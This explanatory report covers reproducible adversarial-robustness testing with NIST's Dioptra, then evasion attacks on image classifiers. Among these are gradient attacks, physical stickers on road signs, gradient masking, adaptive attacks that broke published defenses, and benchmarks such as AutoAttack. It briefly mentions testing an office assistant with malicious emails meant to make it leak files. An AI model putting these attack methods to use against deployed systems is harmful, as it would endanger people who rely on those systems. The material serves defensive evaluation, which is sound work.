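| Snapshot | A saved version of a plugin, entrypoint or other resource | The attack code as it was on the day of the test |

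### Preparing the photographs and the model

NIST's *Dioptra*, the project's package page, lists four installation steps: download the container images, create a deployment folder from a template, initialize it and start the program. Dioptra comes with two workers that run on ordinary processors, one for PyTorch and one for TensorFlow, both common libraries for building neural networks. A supplier that wants to use GPUs has to add a GPU worker, and one whose model needs unusual software can build a custom worker.

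Suppose the supplier has 1,000 test photographs. NIST's *Dioptra 1.1.0 documentation* includes guides to adding a dataset and to mounting a data volume, which means giving the workers access to a folder outside their containers. Someone could replace 50 of the photographs in that folder without changing the plugin, the entrypoint or the settings. Dioptra's history would then show two identical jobs with different results.

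A safer approach is to run a short job that reads the folder once and saves the photographs as an artifact that every later job can use. The supplier should also save the trained model as an artifact, so that "the road-sign classifier" always refers to the same file.

When a worker saves an artifact, Dioptra links it to a snapshot of the plugin that can read it. NIST's *Artifacts* explains that the file stays usable even if somebody changes the plugin later. Users can also register a file by hand, but if they leave out the plugin snapshot, people can only download the file, and other jobs can't use it as an input.

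The attributes NIST lists for an artifact include its size and creation time but not a checksum. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. The supplier should compute checksums for the model and the photographs and include them in its test report. Another laboratory can then confirm that it has the same files before it tries to reproduce the result.

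### Writing the attack and defense as plugins

The sticker test needs five tasks: set the random seed, add a defense to the model, design and apply the stickers, classify the images, and compute robust accuracy. The defense might be a filter that slightly blurs each image before the model classifies it. Several of these tasks can be a few lines of Python that call an existing package.

The supplier also gives every input and output a type, such as a whole number, a string of text or a PyTorch model. According to NIST's *Entrypoints*, Dioptra checks these types before it runs the workflow and flags a mismatch, such as text passed to a task that expects a table of data. This catches these errors before they waste hours of computing time.

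NIST's *Declarative Experiment Description* acknowledges that the check cannot show whether the experiment makes sense. Suppose the supplier designs the stickers using the original model and then tests them on the model with the blur filter. The stickers will probably work less well than they could, because the attack didn't account for the filter, so the defense will look better than it is. If both versions have the type "PyTorch model", Dioptra will accept this arrangement.

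The supplier can prevent this mistake by defining its own types. In Dioptra, a simple type is just a name, and two simple types with different names are incompatible unless one is a subtype of the other. The supplier could call the original model `bare_model` and the version with its defense `complete_classifier`, then register the attack task so that it accepts only a `complete_classifier`. To test without a defense, the supplier can have the defense task return the model unchanged as a `complete_classifier`. The attack will then always target the same model as the final test.

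### Linking the tasks

An entrypoint links its tasks through a task graph, a text file that lists the steps and where each one gets its inputs. The graph is in YAML, a format that uses indentation to show which items belong together. NIST's *Task Graph* gives a short example that sets a random seed, trains a model, adds a defense, makes predictions and computes metrics. A graph for the sticker test could use the same syntax:

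```yaml
set_seed:
  configure_rng:
    seed: $seed

classifier:
  add_defense:
    model: $sign_model
    defense: $defense
  dependencies: [set_seed]

attacked_set:
  add_stickers:
    classifier: $classifier
    photos: $test_set
    max_area: $sticker_area
    steps: $attack_steps
  dependencies: [set_seed]

predictions:
  classify:
    classifier: $classifier
    photos: $attacked_set
  dependencies: [set_seed]

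score:
  robust_accuracy:
    predictions: $predictions
    labels_from: $test_set
```

Each block begins with the name of a step. The next line names the task, and the lines below it give the task's inputs. A dollar sign marks a reference to something defined elsewhere: a setting such as `$sticker_area`, a saved artifact such as `$sign_model`, or another step's output, such as `$classifier`, which passes the defended model to the attack.

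The four settings are `seed`, `defense`, `sticker_area` and `attack_steps`. The supplier declares them as parameters of the entrypoint, and the engineer chooses their values each time she starts a job. The sticker area is the perturbation budget in this test, because it limits how much of the sign the attacker may change. The model and the photographs are artifact parameters, which load files from earlier jobs.

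Dioptra works out the order of the steps from these references. It finishes `attacked_set` before starting `predictions` because the second step uses the first one's output. No step uses the output of `set_seed`, so the `dependencies` lines have to specify that it runs early. If the supplier forgot them, the attack might start before the seed was set, and two jobs with identical settings could give different results without any error message.

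A task can also alter the photographs that later steps use. Suppose the supplier adds a step to measure ordinary accuracy on `$test_set`, and the attack task draws stickers on the original images instead of copies. If the attack runs first, the new step will receive photographs with stickers on them, and the measured ordinary accuracy will be far too low. NIST assumes that tasks never change their inputs but says it can't enforce this, because tasks are ordinary Python functions. The supplier can check its attack task by comparing the photographs before and after it runs.

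The task graph also doesn't save anything. A separate section of the entrypoint, the artifact output graph, lists the outputs to save to disk. The supplier should save the altered photographs and the prediction for each one. If it keeps only the final score, nobody can later look at the images that fooled the classifier or check whether the stickers stayed within the permitted area.

### Running a grid of settings

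The supplier plans to test three sticker areas (2%, 5% and 10%), two numbers of attack steps (10 and 100), two defenses (none and blurring) and five random seeds. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 60 jobs. At 20 minutes each, one worker would need 20 hours and four workers would need five hours. Adding a second model and a second set of photographs would raise the total to 240 jobs.

NIST's *Experiments* describes how to create an experiment and attach entrypoints to it, but doesn't describe a command for running a whole grid. The supplier can run the grid with a short Python script that submits a job for each of the 60 combinations. It should keep the script with the other test files as a record of the planned combinations.

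An overlooked default can spoil a grid of runs. Dioptra lets the supplier give each parameter a default, which the job uses unless someone enters another value. If the seed defaults to 1234 and the script never changes it, all five repeats in each set will use the same random choices. The five scores will be nearly identical, and the supplier may conclude that the result hardly depends on chance when it has tested only one seed.

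When the jobs finish, the Python client can retrieve the metrics for the whole experiment. According to NIST's *Metrics*, the client returns ten results at a time by default, so a script that keeps this setting might average the first ten jobs and ignore the other 50. The client also returns only the latest value of each metric by default, and the user has to request earlier values separately.

Those earlier values help show whether the attack ran long enough. The supplier could record accuracy after every ten attack steps. If accuracy is still falling at step 100, the attack probably needed more steps. If it stopped falling at step 60, the last 40 steps made little difference, though a better attack might still lower accuracy further.

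The supplier should also check the status of all 60 jobs before comparing scores. If four jobs with 100 attack steps and the blur filter ran out of memory, the remaining jobs would include fewer of the strongest attacks on that defense, and a simple average would make it look better. The supplier should fix the problem and rerun the missing jobs, or report that they failed.

### Why a rerun may give a different number

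Dioptra keeps much of what a tester needs to repeat a job. NIST's *Source code for dioptra.client.jobs* lists seven kinds of record: metrics, parameters, artifact parameters, snapshots, status, the log, and a link to a run in MLflow, an open-source program for tracking machine learning experiments. None is specifically for hardware or installed software, so the supplier should add a task that writes those details to the log or saves them as an artifact.

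| Source of variation | What Dioptra keeps | What the tester should add |
|---|---|---|
| Test code | Snapshots of the plugins and entrypoint | The versions of any packages that the plugins import |
| Settings | The parameters of each job | Settings that an imported package chooses by default |
| Random choices | The seed, if it appears in the parameters or task graph | A check that every random number generator uses it |
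| Model and data | Files saved as artifacts | Checksums, and copies of anything in an outside folder |
| Worker software | The queue attached to the entrypoint | The exact container image |
| Hardware | No dedicated record | The processor or GPU, its driver and any time limits |

Random choices are the easiest to control. A computer's random numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. However, a Python program may use several generators, because Python, the numerical library NumPy, and PyTorch each have their own. A task called `configure_rng` controls only the generators that its author included.

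Hardware can change a result even when every seed is the same. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which they add them can slightly change the answer. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU adds many numbers at once and may combine them in a different order on another GPU model, or even on a second run. Over an attack that takes 100 steps, these tiny differences can grow and produce a different sticker.

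Slower hardware can weaken an attack that has a time limit. An attack that stops after 60 seconds might complete 100 steps on a new GPU but only 30 on an old one, even though both jobs have the same settings. Limiting the number of steps instead avoids this problem.

Changes in software can be larger and harder to notice. A new version of an attack package might use a different default step size, while the supplier's plugin would look the same. Containers help by keeping the installed packages together, but only if both runs use the same image. NIST's installation instructions specify images labelled 1.1.0 but take the deployment template from the project's main branch, which may change over time. Two laboratories that follow the same instructions six months apart could therefore start with different configuration files.

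The supplier can find out how much each of these things matters by changing one at a time. It could run the same job twice on one machine, once on a different GPU, and once with a newer version of PyTorch. Suppose the first two runs both leave 620 of the 1,000 photographs correctly labelled, the different GPU leaves 618, and the newer PyTorch leaves 589. Changing the GPU shifted the score by 0.2 percentage points and changing PyTorch shifted it by 3.1, so the supplier would need to investigate the PyTorch change before comparing old results with new ones.

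Fixing the seed makes a job easier to repeat, but it doesn't make the result more representative. A supplier could also run 50 seeds and publish only the most flattering score. It is better to choose the seeds before running the test and report all the results. Turning the five scores into a margin of error is a separate statistical problem.

For a different laboratory to repeat the experiment, the supplier should hand over the plugin files, task graph, grid script, container image, model and photographs. A job number isn't enough, because each Dioptra installation assigns its own, and job 417 will be a different job elsewhere. NIST's documentation has guides to distributing plugins and importing resources, which should make the handover easier if the other laboratory also runs Dioptra. If the supplier can't share the model, the other laboratory can repeat the method on its own model but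 can't reproduce the supplier's result.

### Releases from 2021 to 2026

Sources give either 2021 or 2022 as Dioptra's starting date, apparently because they refer to different events. NIST's citation record dates the documentation by Booth and colleagues to June 14, 2021. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that open-source development started in 2022, and Huang's *NIST re-releases Dioptra tool to combat AI security threats* also says the tool first appeared that year. Dioptra remained in alpha until July 26, 2024, when NIST released version 1.0.0, the first full release.

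NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform*, an entry in the agency's data catalog, lists version 1.0.0, dated July 5, 2024, and version 1.0.1, dated July 24. These numbers can be confusing, but they seem to refer to the catalog entry rather than the software, since NIST describes the second as a metadata update. The entry also shows who built Dioptra. Of its 15 authors, 11 worked for MITRE, which also maintains ATLAS, and four worked for NIST.

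Version 1.0.0 added the web interface, user accounts and, most important for repeatability, the tracking of everything that goes into an experiment. If a report contains results from the alpha version, readers should ask what other records the testers kept.

Dioptra 1.1.0, which NIST's package page listed as the current release in May 2026, offers ready-made containers. The installation instructions for 1.0.0 began with users building the containers on their own computers. Two laboratories that download the same images should start with the same software, avoiding the differences in library versions that might arise if each built its own.

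Security has improved more slowly. Before version 1.0.0, NIST warned that Dioptra lacked the features needed for a robust enterprise security model. Version 1.0.0 introduced user accounts, but NIST described access controls as "coming soon" in both the 1.0.0 and 1.1.0 editions. NIST's component definitions also mention only one user group, which is public. A supplier with a confidential model should probably give each team a separate installation instead of relying on Dioptra to keep the teams' files apart.

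### Language models and remote models

Press accounts in 2024 said that Dioptra could test only models that users could download and run on their own machines. This would have excluded the office assistant's rented model. It is unclear whether NIST has since added direct support for rented models.

The documentation for version 1.1.0 suggests that users can get around the limit, because Dioptra runs Python functions, which can send a prompt to a remote model and save the answer. The company would need a worker with internet access, a safe way to store its password or access key, and its own plugins for sending emails and checking whether the assistant leaked a file. A downloaded language model is simpler to use, since the PyTorch worker can run it if the hardware is powerful enough.

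The company would still have to adapt Dioptra to test language models. NIST's main example remains attacks on predictive AI, and SC Media reported that NIST originally built the tool for image classifiers. The type checks would confirm that a task received text, but not that the text was a convincing malicious email. The company would also have to write code for conversations with several turns and for the assistant's use of tools.

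Dioptra's record is also less complete when the model is remote. The snapshot can include the model's name and the company's code, but not the model's parameters, which stay with the developer. If the developer updates the model under the same name, the company can run an identical job and get different answers. The company should save every prompt, answer and date as an artifact, along with any version number the developer provides. Another tester can use these records to check how the company scored the answers, but not to recreate the old model.

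### When to use Dioptra instead of other software

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python library, supplies attacks and defenses. IBM started it in 2018 and later donated it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation. AppSec Santa, a website that reviews security software, counts more than 55 attack methods and more than 30 defenses in ART. They cover evasion, poisoning, model extraction and inference attacks that reveal private information. The site lists version 1.20.1, from July 2025, as current.

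ART and Dioptra work well together because a Dioptra plugin can import ART and call one of its attacks, while Dioptra schedules the job and keeps the records. The worker needs ART installed, and the supplier should record which version it used, because a reader who knows only that the test ran in Dioptra can infer almost nothing about the strength of the attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute developed Inspect, a framework for evaluating language models. A tester supplies a set of prompts, a procedure for getting answers from the model, and a method of scoring those answers. Inspect can send prompts to remote models and let a model use tools, and it logs each conversation. It is therefore a more natural starting point for testing the office assistant, although the company still has to write realistic emails and define what counts as a leak.

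| Software | Main function | What the tester still has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Dioptra | Runs workflows and keeps their history | Attacks, defenses, data and scoring, either as new code or from other packages |
| ART | Supplies attacks and defenses, mostly for predictive models | A model, data, a plan for the experiment and a system for keeping records |
| Inspect | Runs evaluations of language models and agents | Suitable prompts, a realistic setup and a definition of success |

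A researcher who wants to try one attack on one image model doesn't need Dioptra. They will get an answer sooner with ART and a short script, and can keep the script, settings and software versions in an ordinary code repository. A larger team may already have most of what Dioptra offers if it uses containers and tracks its experiments in MLflow. Learning Dioptra's plugins, types and entrypoints would then take time without adding much.

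Dioptra is more useful when several people need to run many combinations and return to them later. The supplier's 60 jobs fit that description, especially if the supplier plans to repeat them before each software update. An auditor could also ask to see the snapshot behind a published score instead of relying on someone's memory of the settings. NIST's intended users for Dioptra include a model's developers, buyers and auditors, as well as organizers of research challenges.

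It is unclear how many of these people use Dioptra. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development lists the tool in a catalog (OECD, *Dioptra*), but a listing doesn't show that anyone has used it. NIST's package page describes intended uses but doesn't list any adopters. Some US government testing also uses other systems. For example, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced in July that it had extended its own Mjölnir testbed to language models and agents.

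This uncertainty matters if the supplier hopes Dioptra will make its results easier to compare with other companies' results. The supplier should first ask those companies what software they use. If they don't run Dioptra, the supplier can still save the altered photographs, labels and predictions in common file formats, so that any laboratory can recalculate the scores with a few lines of code.

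## Testing predictive models against altered inputs

An auditor can see from Dioptra's records which attack the supplier ran, but not whether a stronger attack would have given a much lower score. In evasion tests, the same classifier may answer nearly 80% of inputs correctly under one attack and about 1% under another. To judge such a score, a tester needs to know how the attack searches for input changes that cause errors and how that search can fail.

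### How much the attacker may change

A color photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high is a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Testing software usually scales these numbers to between 0 and 1. An evasion attack adds a change, δ, to the list. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of δ, which researchers measure in several ways.

| Measure | Definition | What a budget allows |
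|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any one number | A small change everywhere |
| ℓ2 | The square root of the sum of the squared changes | A moderate change in a few places or a tiny one everywhere |
| ℓ1 | The sum of the sizes of all the changes | A fixed total, however the attacker divides it |
| ℓ0 | How many pixels the attacker changes | Any change at all to a limited number of pixels |

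A common budget for small images is an ℓ∞ of 8/255. Image files usually store each number as one of 256 levels, so this budget lets the attacker change each number by up to 8 levels, or about 0.031 on the scaled image. Using the full budget on all 3,072 numbers gives an ℓ2 size of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times another common budget, an ℓ2 of 0.5. A report therefore has to name the measure as well as ε, and it may also have to explain the scaling. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the same change as 0.05 on one version of the ℓ2 scale and 0.01 on another.

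The budget also has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) discusses a defense whose developers claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits with 55 altered pixels. Earlier research had found that altering 25 pixels could change which digit people saw. With 55 altered, the original label may be wrong, so matching it isn't good evidence of robustness.

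### One step and many steps

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes the whole image in one step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero). The attack moves each number by the full ε in that direction and leaves it unchanged if its entry is zero.

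This works because many tiny changes add up. Near the original image, the loss rises by about δ · ∇x L, which means multiplying each number's change by its entry in the gradient and adding the results. No other change within the ℓ∞ budget makes this sum larger. If the entries in the gradient have an average size of 0.02, the loss rises by about 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.02, or 1.93. If the classifier gave "stop" a probability of 0.9, its loss was 0.11. The attack raises the loss to about 2.03, which corresponds to a probability of 0.13.

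In one of the 2014 experiments, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. But the one-step method relies on an approximation that becomes less accurate as the image moves away from the original. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the method's designers wanted speed rather than the best possible change, and that several smaller steps give better results.

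Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes those smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α · sign(∇x L(θ, x_i, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Proj brings the image back within the budget. For ℓ∞, it clips each number to within ε of its original value. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, so a second run from a different point may succeed where the first failed. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a framework for automated robustness tests, uses a budget of 8/255, a step of about 2/255 and 100 steps by default. Four steps are enough to move a number from its original value to the edge of the budget, and the other 96 let it change direction as the gradient changes.

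Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. The supplier of the road-sign classifier might need to test both, because reading "stop" as "speed limit 50" is more dangerous than reading it as "yield". Untargeted attacks are easier to carry out, so they test a defense more strictly. But Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because confusing two similar dog breeds may not be a meaningful failure.

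### Counting the images that survive

Suppose the supplier tests the classifier on 1,000 photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The classifier labels 950 correctly before any attack, so its clean accuracy is 95%. It labels 620 correctly after the one-step attack and 410 after PGD, so its robust accuracy is 62% under the one-step attack and 41% under PGD.

The supplier should count a photograph as correct only if it survives every attack. Averaging the two accuracies to get 51.5% would make no sense, because an attacker can choose the better attack, and one with a copy of the model can try both on every photograph and keep whichever works. If the one-step attack fools the model on 12 of the 410 photographs that survived PGD, 398 remain, and the supplier should report 39.8%. The same rule applies to repeated runs of PGD from different starting points. Athalye and colleagues recommend it too.

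| Test | Correct photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 950 | 95% |
| One-step attack | 620 | 62% |
| PGD | 410 | 41% |
| Strongest attack on each photograph | 398 | 39.8% |

The attack success rate needs a clear denominator. PGD turned 540 of the 950 correct answers into wrong ones, a success rate of 56.8%. A team that divided all 590 wrong answers by 1,000 would report 59%, which includes 50 mistakes the classifier made without the attack.

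Even 39.8% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because other permitted changes might still make the model misclassify some of the 398 photographs. If such changes exist for 100 of them, the true figure is 29.8%.

Real models show a similar spread. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a defended model with 86.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its robust accuracy ranged from 49.1% to 62.3%, depending on the attack. A company could make such a model look 13 points more robust by quoting only the higher figure instead of only the lower one.

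### Attacks without the model's gradient

A black-box attacker can't calculate the gradient but may be able to estimate it. If the classifier returns probabilities, the attacker can make one of the image's numbers slightly larger, then slightly smaller, and compare the resulting probabilities. Doing this for each of the 3,072 numbers would take 6,144 queries per step, so practical attacks use more efficient searches. If the classifier returns only a label, the attacker can start with an image the classifier gets wrong and move it gradually toward the original while keeping the label wrong. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

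A transfer attack may need no queries to the target model. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs PGD on it and uses the resulting image against the target. Different models often learn similar boundaries between labels, so the image may fool both.

Transfer attacks are easy to run, but a low success rate is weak evidence of security. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. In *RobustBlack* (2024), attacks on defended models worked better when the substitute model was also defended, but the best success rate against the strongest defense was still only 12.5%. The supplier shouldn't report this kind of result as "87.5% secure", because someone with the real model could attack it using its gradient.

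### Stickers and other physical attacks

An attacker with a sticker can make large changes, but only within a limited area of the sign and in colors a printer can produce. PGD still works if the software keeps the pixels outside that area fixed.

The sticker also has to work as the car approaches. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles this by averaging the gradient over many simulated views:

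g = (1/n) · Σ ∇x L(θ, tᵢ(x), y)

Each tᵢ is a random change in distance, angle, lighting or blur. The attack then uses g instead of the ordinary gradient, so it favors a sticker that works in most views over one that works perfectly in a single photograph.

Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which black and white stickers made a classifier misread road signs under various physical conditions. Object detectors, which must first find the sign in a larger scene, are harder to attack because the stickers must work at several positions and sizes. A supplier that tests only cropped photographs of signs may therefore get a different result from one that tests the car's whole vision system.

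Finally, the supplier has to print the stickers and photograph them, since simulations may leave out glare, ink colors or the camera's processing. Suppose the camera takes 30 images during one approach and the classifier misreads nine, for an attack success rate of 30% per image. The attack succeeds if the car acts on a single reading, but fails if the car takes a majority vote. The report should include both the image results and the car's final decision.

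Real attackers may not calculate gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing websites that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. A high robust accuracy at 8/255 would be weak evidence that a model can resist such tricks, so the supplier should also test the model against stickers that an ordinary vandal might make.

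### How a weak test makes a model look robust

Suppose the supplier adds a filter that rounds every pixel value in the image to one of 16 levels. A very small change to a pixel value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the classifier appears to withstand the attack. A larger change can still alter the rounded value and fool the classifier. The filter has hidden the gradient without eliminating the images that cause errors, a problem known as gradient masking.

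Athalye and colleagues identify three ways a defense's design can make a model's gradient hard to use in an attack. It may include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. It may add randomness, so that each calculation gives a different gradient. Or it may run the image through so many rounds of processing that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

Each problem has a remedy. For rounding, the tester can run the complete defense to get the classifier's answer, but calculate the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), gives a gradient that is slightly wrong but often good enough. EOT handles randomness by averaging over many random choices. The third problem may need BPDA or a different mathematical description of the image.

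A tester can look for five warning signs:

- The one-step attack beats PGD. This suggests that PGD got stuck, because it should find stronger changes.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. As with the supplier's stickers, this suggests a mistake in the stronger test. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one defended classifier kept 78.84% accuracy under white-box PGD but 48.76% under a black-box version. An attack designed for the defense reduced it to 0.98%.
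- The attack fails even with no limit on the change. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers for marks on paper ballots with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. One classifier still scored 16% under a repeated attack, when the figure should have been zero.
- Random guessing finds harmful changes that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so success shouldn't fall and would normally rise.

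These checks take little effort. *Auto-ART* automates the second check by flagging a large enough gap between white-box and black-box results. But passing all five doesn't prove that a defense works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to use the list as conclusive evidence, although it doesn't cover every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

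### Adaptive attacks on published defenses

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. All nine were said to resist white-box attackers, but none came with a mathematical proof. The researchers rebuilt the defenses and attacked each under the conditions described in its paper. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the attacks completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the other.

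Two years later, researchers were testing nearly all new defenses with adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the particular defense. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defenses from three leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one, showing that researchers can test a defense with an adaptive attack and still overstate how well it works. They picked the 13 to cover a variety of methods, so the result doesn't mean that every defense published at the time was weak.

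| Defense | Study that attacked it | Original accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which splits pixel values into levels | Athalye and colleagues | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which tries to clean the image | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
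| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes across several models | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | Under 5% |
| Training several models to disagree in their errors | Tramèr and colleagues | 48% | 0% |
| Mixing the input with other images | Tramèr and colleagues | About 57% | 43.9% |

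Some original papers already contained warning signs. In the thermometer paper, a black-box attack lowered accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, so a classifier choosing among ten equally common labels couldn't get more than 10% right.

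The defense that trained several models to disagree looked stronger than it was because its developers had run PGD for only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and more steps made no difference. Running the attack three times on each image lowered accuracy to 7%. A different type of attack lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack lowered it to 0%. The developers had tried several attacks, but most were similar to PGD and tended to fail in the same way.

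Tramèr and colleagues conclude that testers can't automate adaptive attacks and must design each one for the defense it targets. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether language model agents could design such attacks. One agent cut a defense's accuracy from 84.6% to 0.6%, but no agent had a recorded success against any of six defenses in another group. The agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. For now, an automatic test is a sensible first check, but a person should still examine how the defense might have interfered with it.

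Some defenses withstand careful adaptive attacks. In *Keep It Real*, defenses that rebuilt each image with realistic detail lost only a little accuracy under adaptive attacks. The result is more convincing because ordinary white-box PGD was the best or nearly the best attack on one of these defenses, which is what we should expect when the gradient is useful to the attacker.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

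AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks that testers don't have to tune for each model, which makes weak settings less likely. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, the third is another white-box attack, and the fourth is a black-box attack called Square. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare image classifiers.

In a late-2020 copy of the leaderboard, the best model in the main CIFAR-10 category had 65.87% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An ordinary model had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Four published defenses had robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%.

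*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the best robust accuracy in that category was 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. This is progress, but the attack still turns the best model's answer from right to wrong on about 18% of the images. None of the 98 models in the category was newer than 2024. The images are tiny and cover ten kinds of animals and vehicles, so the ranking can't predict how well a road-sign classifier will resist stickers.

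Scores can differ even when two papers mention AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and left out one of the four attacks, and its scores were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. The paper and Bunzel's list also name different models as first on CIFAR-10, so anyone citing a rank should give the date of the leaderboard.

One budget can hide important differences too. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks (2025)* reports AutoAttack results for two methods of adversarial training:

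| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with ten steps | 46.95% | 33.30% | 22.29% | 11.48% |
| A faster method, FreeAT | 40.23% | 28.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The faster method looks like a reasonable trade-off at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but it fails completely at 16/255. A graph of accuracy against budget would show this, along with any attack that stopped improving as the budget grew.

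AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. The 2020 leaderboard listed one k-Winners-Take-All model at 18.5% robust accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues reduced another version of the same defense to 0.16%. The networks differed, so the gap doesn't measure AutoAttack's error exactly. RobustBench accepts only models that meet certain restrictions, because its standard attacks don't suit every defense. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. A supplier with an unusual defense should run AutoAttack and then design its own attack.

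### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training is one of the few defenses that have held up under strong attacks. Instead of minimizing the loss on ordinary images, the developer minimizes it on the worst altered versions that an attack can find:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

For each batch of training images, the software runs PGD to find harmful changes, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment requires about 11 gradient calculations instead of one.

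Athalye and colleagues couldn't disprove the published claims for this method in 2018. Their summary lists its robust accuracy as 47%, and the late-2020 leaderboard, which used stronger tests, lists 44.04% for the model from the same paper. The accuracy of several other defenses had fallen to zero.

The attack used during training has to be strong. With thermometer encoding, developers trained against an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, and the final model's 30% accuracy under attack was lower than that of adversarial training alone. Robustness may also be limited to the kind of change used in training. A model trained with faint changes to every pixel hasn't necessarily learned to ignore stickers, so the supplier should include images with stickers in both training and testing.

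Adversarial training usually also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, known as clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 defended models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The last column below includes only defended models for which he found the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture (arrangement of layers).

| Images and budget | Mean clean accuracy of defended models | Mean robust accuracy | Mean change in clean accuracy from an ordinary model |
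|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −13.96 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

Bunzel also gives larger accuracy gaps by comparing each defended model with the best ordinary model of any kind. Those gaps are useful to a buyer who can choose any model, but they combine the effect of the defense with the effect of different architectures. Even the comparisons between models with the same architecture aren't controlled experiments, because he took the ordinary models' accuracies from other projects and papers, whose training methods may have differed.

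Whether a defense is worth the lost accuracy on normal images depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary road-sign classifier is right on 97% of normal images and none of the attacked ones, while a defended classifier is right on 90% of normal images and 50% of attacked ones. The defense adds 7 errors per 100 normal images and prevents 50 per 100 attacked images. It reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than about 12% of the images, which is very unlikely on a road. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the break-even point falls to about 0.14%. A supplier might instead keep the ordinary classifier and rely more on the stored map.

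### Certified robustness

A certificate proves that no change within a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. Formal verification methods can produce one by analyzing the network's arithmetic, but they are difficult to use on large networks. Randomized smoothing works on larger networks. Vassilev and colleagues credit Lecuyer and colleagues with proposing it and Cohen and colleagues with improving it.

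The software makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The original network labels all the copies, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. If pA is the probability of that label and pB is the probability of the runner-up, the answer can't change for any alteration with an ℓ2 size smaller than

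R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

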